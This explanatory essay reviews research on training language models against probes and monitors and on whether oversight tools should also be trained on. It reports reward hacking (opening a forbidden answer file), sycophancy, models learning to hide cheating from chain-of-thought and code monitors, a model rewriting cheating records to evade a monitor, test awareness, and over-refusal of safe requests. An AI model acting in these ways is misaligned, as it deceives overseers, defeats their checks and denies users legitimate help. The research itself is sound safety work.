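Preference training compares two answers to the same prompt, so a detector's score can help only if it differs between them. Subtracting λ times the score from each answer's reward changes the gap between the rewards by −λ(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the two scores. If both answers score 0.2, the gap stays the same.

Training on preference pairs like these can make a model sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the language model OLMo 3 7B abandoned correct answers to exam questions when told it was wrong. Preference training raised the share of answers it abandoned from 12% to 32%, although the training examples didn't show a model giving in this way.

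The preferred answers mostly came from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a small Qwen model that gives in much less often. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in these pairs, the rate fell to 0.6%. The signal therefore seems to be spread across the whole dataset, in differences between the two models' answers that look harmless individually.

Fel and colleagues tried several ways to keep OLMo from learning to be sycophantic. A language-model judge rated less than 1% of the answers in the preference data as sycophantic, and more of these were rejected answers than preferred ones. Removing the 30,000 pairs that their probe flagged most strongly reduced sycophancy only slightly. Neither subtracting the probe's score from the reward nor inoculation prompting did better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy but also reduces what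 else the model learns.

Rewards based on a detector's score can work when the behaviour is visible in individual answers. Bhalla and colleagues used them to undo formatting habits learned in preference training, such as bold text and emoji.

A reliance penalty, which limits how much the model's preference between two answers depends on the sycophancy direction, worked best on sycophancy. It kept sycophancy near its earlier level while preserving the benchmark gains from preference training, in models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Only the gradient × input version worked this well. The noise and shuffle versions failed, although they had done well on the bird photographs.

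The original sycophancy direction remained a fairly good detector after this training, although its AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931. A refitted linear probe still separated the test replies perfectly. However, those replies followed templates such as "I stand corrected" and "I disagree", so a probe could do well by recognising the wording, which would be harder with subtler sycophancy.

### Leaving a forbidden file closed

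Cheating in a task with a numerical reward is better suited to a detector's score, because the model cheats only some of the time. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on a number puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives a range containing the target, and the exact value is in a file that the model must not open. Solving the puzzle earns a reward of 1 on the first attempt and 0.9 on the second, whether or not the model opened the file.

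Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of runs that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The share that solved the puzzle without opening the file fell to zero.

The researchers then reduced each run's reward by a penalty based on a hidden-state score. They took the run's highest score at any token and compared it with those of the other runs in a group of 32. A run one standard deviation above the group's average lost up to 0.4 of its reward. They tried all three ways of using the score, with a larger Qwen model as the frozen reader. Each almost eliminated peeking, and the rate of solving without the file reached 0.96 to 0.98. A random direction had no such effect. Leaving peeking runs out of the training data worked in only one of three seeds, perhaps because it does not penalize peeking.

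The researchers call solving without the file "honest", but the target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could get the full reward by learning this pattern, which the rules allowed. They also didn't test a direct penalty for opening the file, which a simple log can detect. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reading hidden states is better than checking what the model does.

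The change carried over to chess puzzles that the model had not trained on, where a forbidden file held the best move. The original model opened the file in 30% of episodes and solved the puzzle without it in 26%. Ordinary training on the number puzzle raised peeking in chess to 99%, while every version trained with a hidden-state score peeked in at most 0.4% of episodes. The rate of solving without the file rose to between 48% and 60% when the probe read the current model, and to 71% when it read the frozen one. However, both tasks put the answer in a file that the model is told not to open, so a model that had learned only to avoid forbidden files would pass both tests.

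*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reported less encouraging results. Simple probe penalties gave limited protection against reward hacking, though better-designed penalties worked better in some settings.

### Harmful answers

For harmful answers, a detector's score can supply the whole behavioural signal, with no separate reward for solving a task. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, let the gradient pass through the score. They worked independently of Goodfire and used two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been disabled. Each token adds this amount to the loss:

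probe loss = max(0, 1 + z)

Here z is the probe's score, which is positive when the probe detects harm. A second term limits changes to the model's answers on harmless requests.

With a fixed probe, this loss fell to zero while average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations had crossed the probe's boundary, but the model still gave harmful answers. Refitting the probe after every update made the training much more effective.

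The resulting models still rarely refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas that it called a "bomb dish". Many other answers were garbled, especially from Mistral. The probe loss penalises activations associated with harm but gives no example of a good answer.

The same method worked more cleanly for honesty, and the model's answers stayed coherent. On a test that pressures a model to contradict its own stated beliefs, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several. But *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that training against deception detectors can produce either honesty or concealment, so the details of such training matter.

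Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment with the score as a reward. They used the difference of means between harmful and safe answers, read from either the current model or a frozen copy of the original. The table gives their results for Mistral. The second column shows harmfulness when the researchers wrote the start of a compliant answer for the model to continue. The safe requests are harmless but look dangerous. The researchers did not use the new safe requests to choose which version of each model to report.

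| Training | Harmfulness | With a compliant opening | Safe requests answered | New safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.81 | 98% | 91% |
| Preferences from a text judge | 0.25 | 0.55 | 92% | 91% |
| Gradient through a refitted probe | 0.16 | 0.21 | 98% | 91% |
| Reward, current model | 0.01 | 0.05 | 80% | 72% |
| Reward, frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.04 | 80% | 67% |

The reward almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model refused many more safe requests. In Llama, the frozen-copy reward also reduced harmfulness to 0.01, and the model answered 86% of the first set of safe requests and 81% of a new set. The researchers reported only versions that answered at least 80% of the first set. At the strength that Libon and colleagues used, the probe loss reduced harmfulness to between 0.05 and 0.07, but the models then answered only 36% to 52% of the safe requests.

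Part of the reward's advantage comes from the choice of direction. When the researchers replaced the difference of means with fitted probes that still read the frozen copy, Mistral's harmfulness with a compliant opening was 0.31 to 0.32, compared with 0.04 for the difference of means. As in the bird experiments, the best detector was not the best training direction.

The reward also has to reach the words that lead to harm, which may come before the probe reacts. The researchers therefore charged each token for the scores that follow:

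cost of token t = zₜ + γzₜ₊₁ + γ²zₜ₊₂ + ...

If three tokens score 0, 0 and 4 and γ is 0.5, their penalties are 1, 2 and 4. Looking ahead about 1 to 10 tokens worked best. A horizon of 100 tokens spread the penalty over too much of the answer, including the opening that the researchers had written.

Optimising only the text caused problems in longer runs. After 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama, harmfulness was still about 0.01, but the models responded to harmful prompts with long moralising passages or strings of refusals. Mistral answered only 40% of the safe requests, and Llama 58%. Scoring with a frozen copy prevents the model from changing the activations that determine its reward, but the model can still learn to write bad text that scores well. Training through the probe also degraded the text in long runs, and one Mistral answer ended in a string of repeated letters.

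### What the probes can still detect

The original probe's performance after training depended heavily on how the score was used in training. The table compares its performance on the trained models, using balanced accuracy for file-peeking and AUROC for harmful answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Chance is 0.5 for both measures.

| Test | Before training | Gradient through the score | Score only as a reward |
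|---|---|---|---|
| File-peeking | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Harmful answers | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

All these figures come from Fel and colleagues. The file-peeking results are averages over three seeds, but the harmfulness results come from one seed. A further control also suggests that the gradient caused the damage. The researchers trained a model with a loss computed on the frozen copy, then repeated the run with an added loss whose gradient passed through a fixed probe on the model's own activations. Adding this second loss lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama.

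In both tests, a refitted linear probe could still detect the behaviour after training with the gradient, scoring 0.97 to 0.98 on file-peeking and 0.84 to 0.86 on harmful answers. Libon and colleagues also found that refitted probes worked almost as well as before, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. The information had mostly stayed in the activations, in a form that the old probe detected poorly.

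For file-peeking, the researchers had the trained model process runs written by the original model, then tested the probes on the resulting activations. This keeps the text constant, so the comparison measures only changes in the activations. It doesn't test whether a probe would catch a kind of cheating that appeared only after training.

The toxicity experiments support the same conclusion, though less clearly. When the gradient passed through the score, the training probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary training, and a refitted probe reached 0.973. When a probe chose the preference pairs, refitted probes reached 0.926, compared with 0.770 when the text classifier chose them. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to distinguish answers by their probe scores encourages the model to keep the features the probe uses. This remains a hypothesis because each method had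 only one noisy run.

Prasad and colleagues also found that their reward probes identified successful corrections about equally well using the original model's activations or the trained model's. The researchers could therefore discard the frozen copy of the original model after training and use the probes on the trained model.

The old probe can become worse than chance if training through it continues. After 400 updates, its AUROC in Mistral was 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones. Refitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. Nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher, which suggests that the model's linear encoding of harmfulness had changed but had not been replaced by a nonlinear one.

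But as in the bird experiments, the original probe can also still work after a large change in the concept's direction. Training Mistral with rewards from the frozen copy rotated the difference of means by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe's AUROC was still 0.84. So measuring how far a concept's direction has moved is a poor substitute for testing the probe on labelled examples.

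## Should the internals used for oversight also be trained on?

Developers also use internal readings, such as probe scores, to check whether a trained model is deceiving them or has noticed that it is being tested. Training a model to score well on these readings may make it safer, but it also makes a good score weaker evidence of safety. Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is worthwhile.

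### The case against

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made the argument in 2022. Training against a detector of bad thoughts, he wrote, partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), turned this into a rule: train only on what a model outputs, never on what a tool reveals about how it got there. The argument runs as follows:

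1. Developers need a way to check a model's alignment that is independent of its training.
2. Training on a measure makes it less useful as a check.
3. Readings of a model's internals are among the few independent checks available.
4. Developers should therefore not train on them.

Behavioural tests alone can't provide the independent check, because a model may behave well only when it detects a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports signs of test awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits. Most of these signs didn't appear in the model's text and were found with a tool that describes activations in words. The same tool found such signs in only 0.3% of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions. When Anthropic suppressed the activation directions for test awareness in an earlier version of the model, misbehaviour rose modestly, mostly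 through helping people with harmful requests.

The best-known evidence that training on a measure makes it less reliable comes from chains of thought. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model whenever a monitor detected an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. The penalty helped at first, but with more training the model kept cheating and stopped writing about it. However, the monitor couldn't see the model's actions. Josh Levy argues, in a comment cited in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), that this made hiding the intention the easiest way to avoid the penalty.

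An experiment in Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview shows how much repeated feedback from a monitor can help a model evade it. The researchers asked the model to rewrite records of cheating so that a monitor would be less likely to flag them. With one attempt per record, it never got a case below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning, it succeeded in about 40% of cases. This monitor also read text rather than activations, so the experiment supports the general premise but doesn't settle whether it holds for activations.

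The premise that internal readings are a valuable check has weaker support. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to use them to assess the models definitively. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has argued that researchers haven't yet shown internals to be important for anything except detecting misuse. The Mythos Preview findings suggest that internals are already useful for more than that, although the tool's descriptions are hard to verify.

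### How much a held-out check is worth

Matt MacDermott argues that using a detector to reject models is very different from training against it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts his example, in which only 10% of a developer's training methods produce aligned models. A detector passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer trains against the detector instead, and fooling it is easy, every model passes, and a model that passes has only a 10% chance of being aligned.

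The comparison changes if training sometimes fixes misalignment. The detector would have caught 81 of the misaligned models. If training makes a fraction r of these aligned and teaches the rest to fool the detector, the number of aligned models is 10 + 81r. Training therefore produces a higher proportion of aligned models than rejection when r is above about 0.49. It also wastes fewer models, because rejection discards 82 of every 100, which would be impractical if each one took months to train. But once every model passes, the detector can't identify the misaligned ones, so the developer needs another check.

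### The case for

Nanda defends research on training with internals, though he doesn't claim developers should already use it on their most advanced models. He argues that some goals are easier to specify with internals than with outputs, such as having a model do the right thing for the right reason and not only because it knows someone is watching. All alignment training optimises an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and he considers it an empirical question whether internals are a worse stand-in than outputs.

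He is more concerned about using internals to make a model safer than about using them to teach it to write cleaner code, because safety training is more likely to damage the tools that detect deception. He is also wary of refitting a probe regularly during training, because this pushes the model towards activations that no probe can read. Training against a fixed probe is more likely to leave the information available to a new one. But refitting also made the training more effective in the experiments on harmful answers.

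Goodfire's essay proposes a more ambitious approach, "intentional design", in which developers would use interpretability tools to see what each training example would teach a model and then choose which lessons to keep. A language model with a written set of principles could eventually make that choice. The essay accepts that simple ways of training against a probe fail, and proposes to avoid working against gradient descent, for example by computing rewards from a frozen copy of the model. It also says that all proposed ways of preserving an independent check are still hypothetical, and that developers would have to test them extensively before using them on an advanced model.

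Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. In February 2026, the month the essay appeared, the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). In its funding announcement, Goodfire lists reducing hallucinations through this kind of training among its achievements. Bronson Schoen, replying to Nanda, worried about what would happen if someone sold such a technique. He expects companies to adopt a useful method unless someone has already shown that it teaches models to hide misbehaviour, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

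*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (williawa, 2026) explains why using a probe's score only as a reward might work. Suppose a model cheats in 16 of 32 attempts, and an accurate probe catches 15 of them. Of the 17 attempts that aren't penalized, 16 are honest, so training mostly reinforces honesty.

But these numbers describe only the start of training. Suppose honest attempts earn a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while undetected cheating always earns 1. Undetected cheating then earns twice as much on average, so further training will favour it even if it was rare at first. A probe-based reward is therefore safest when honest behaviour can earn about as much as undetected cheating, as it could in the file-peeking experiment.

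The detector's accuracy matters too. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment by the research group FAR in which the training data favoured lies that a detector missed. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained with reinforcement learning learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time.

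### The analogy with compassion

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. His *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) calls the straightforward version of this training "almost definitely a very bad idea". But he thinks human brains do something similar without the most obvious failure. People can feel distress when they believe a distant friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear it. The brain's reward system must therefore respond to beliefs, much as a training reward can depend on a probe's output.

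Byrnes suggests that this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. Reward changes what a person wants, while beliefs change to improve predictions. For example, distress at the news of a friend's illness doesn't directly train a person to stop believing the news. A language model has no such separation. Its weights determine both what it represents and what it does, so a training reward can change the activations that the probe reads.

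Separate updating stops the reward from directly creating hidden deception, but the reward can still select for it. If a system already has a way to deceive that the detector misses, and happens to use it, the reward will make that deception more common. Similarly, someone who finds a friend's illness distressing might help, but might also stop calling. Byrnes acknowledges that human compassion often fails in everyday life, and he later added a correction to the post.

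Computing the reward from a frozen copy of a language model partly separates the model's beliefs from its desires. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* ranks the options by how much alignment they gain relative to the interpretability they lose. From worst to best, they are passing the gradient through the probe, using the probe's score as a reward, computing that reward from a frozen copy, and Byrnes's full separation of beliefs and desires. The experiments support ranking the gradient method last. They don't establish that a frozen copy preserves probes better than a reward computed from the current model, and full separation remains untested in language models.

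### Would another tool still work?

Schoen argues that internals differ from other training signals because developers have nothing else to check if training on internals makes them unreliable. If training on outputs teaches a model to hide its behaviour, developers can still look at its reasoning, and if the reasoning becomes unreliable, they can look at its activations. Nanda replies that "internals" covers many different tools, so if a linear probe stops working, a nonlinear probe or a probe for a related concept may still work.

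Goodfire suggests using some tools for training and others for testing. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as sparse autoencoders. Testing happens less often, so it can use tools that need more compute, such as activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. Goodfire adds that the most successful tools share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, so one change in the activations might stop several of them from working.

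How much a second detector helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose training against one detector has left 50 aligned models and 50 misaligned ones, all of which pass it. A second detector passes 90% of the aligned models. If it also catches 90% of the misaligned ones, 45 aligned models and 5 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 90% chance of being aligned. If it instead misses every misaligned model that the first detector missed, 45 aligned models and all 50 misaligned ones pass, and the chance falls to 47%.

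Developers can't tell which of these cases applies from a tool's accuracy on ordinary models. They would need to train several models against the first tool, including some models with known faults, and then measure what the second tool misses. An experiment by Anthropic, also described in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, gives some reason for optimism. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could learn to hide flaws in code from a monitor that read only the code, or from one that read its reasoning. When trained against both, it couldn't use its reasoning to improve its success. But the training used both monitors, so the experiment doesn't show that a third, held-out monitor would have stayed accurate.

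### The limits of refitting

In the experiments on file-peeking and harmful answers, a refitted probe recovered much of what the original had lost. But refitting needs labelled examples, and those behaviours were easy to label. If a model has learned to deceive people successfully, developers may not know which of its answers to label as deceptive.

They could instead fit the probe to staged examples, but these may differ from the real behaviour. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a probe for test awareness from pairs of prompts, one describing the situation as a test and the other not. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the tool that describes activations in words. Anthropic had no reliable labels to check either one against.

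The experiments on detector scores also used fairly short training runs and much smaller models than the ones developers most want to check. A more capable model might reason about how a probe works and look for ways around it. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* accepts that its argument probably fails against a superintelligence that does this.

Leaving internals out of training wouldn't keep an old probe accurate. Dingeto's probes fell to near chance during ordinary continued training. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on a coding task damaged general deception probes, and that adding a probe penalty to the reward didn't increase the shift in activations. Developers therefore have to keep testing and refitting their probes whether or not they train on internals. The decision should depend on whether refitted probes are less reliable after training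 on internals than after the same amount of ordinary training.

### What the laboratories say

Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview states, "We do not train against any chains-of-thought or activations-based monitoring". It gives two exceptions, both involving chains of thought. Filters that could read the reasoning had selected some of the training examples, and in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the code that computes rewards. The statement concerns training against monitors, so it doesn't rule out other uses of activations, such as preventative steering. The report covers only one model, so the statement may not apply to later ones.

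Anthropic treats its monitoring and audits as a held-out test set. When staff find a problem this way, they build a separate evaluation to test fixes and take the training data from a third source. The findings still influence training indirectly. Mowshowitz warns that any such influence adds some pressure to evade the monitor, even when the monitor's score is never part of a reward. Avoiding that pressure completely would mean never acting on the monitor's findings, so Anthropic's approach is a reasonable compromise.

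Complicated training software can also cause a company to break its own policy by accident. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for letting such accidents recur. It adds that Anthropic's safety case relies little on readable reasoning, and that the company probably takes more care over the parts that matter more. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report again discusses the exposure of reasoning to grading.

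OpenAI's public advice is about written reasoning. Baker and colleagues recommended against putting strong optimisation pressure on the chains of thought of advanced models, and Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the ability to monitor them as an important part of the company's safety strategy. OpenAI and Google appear to have made no equivalent statement about activations, although their system cards may contain one.
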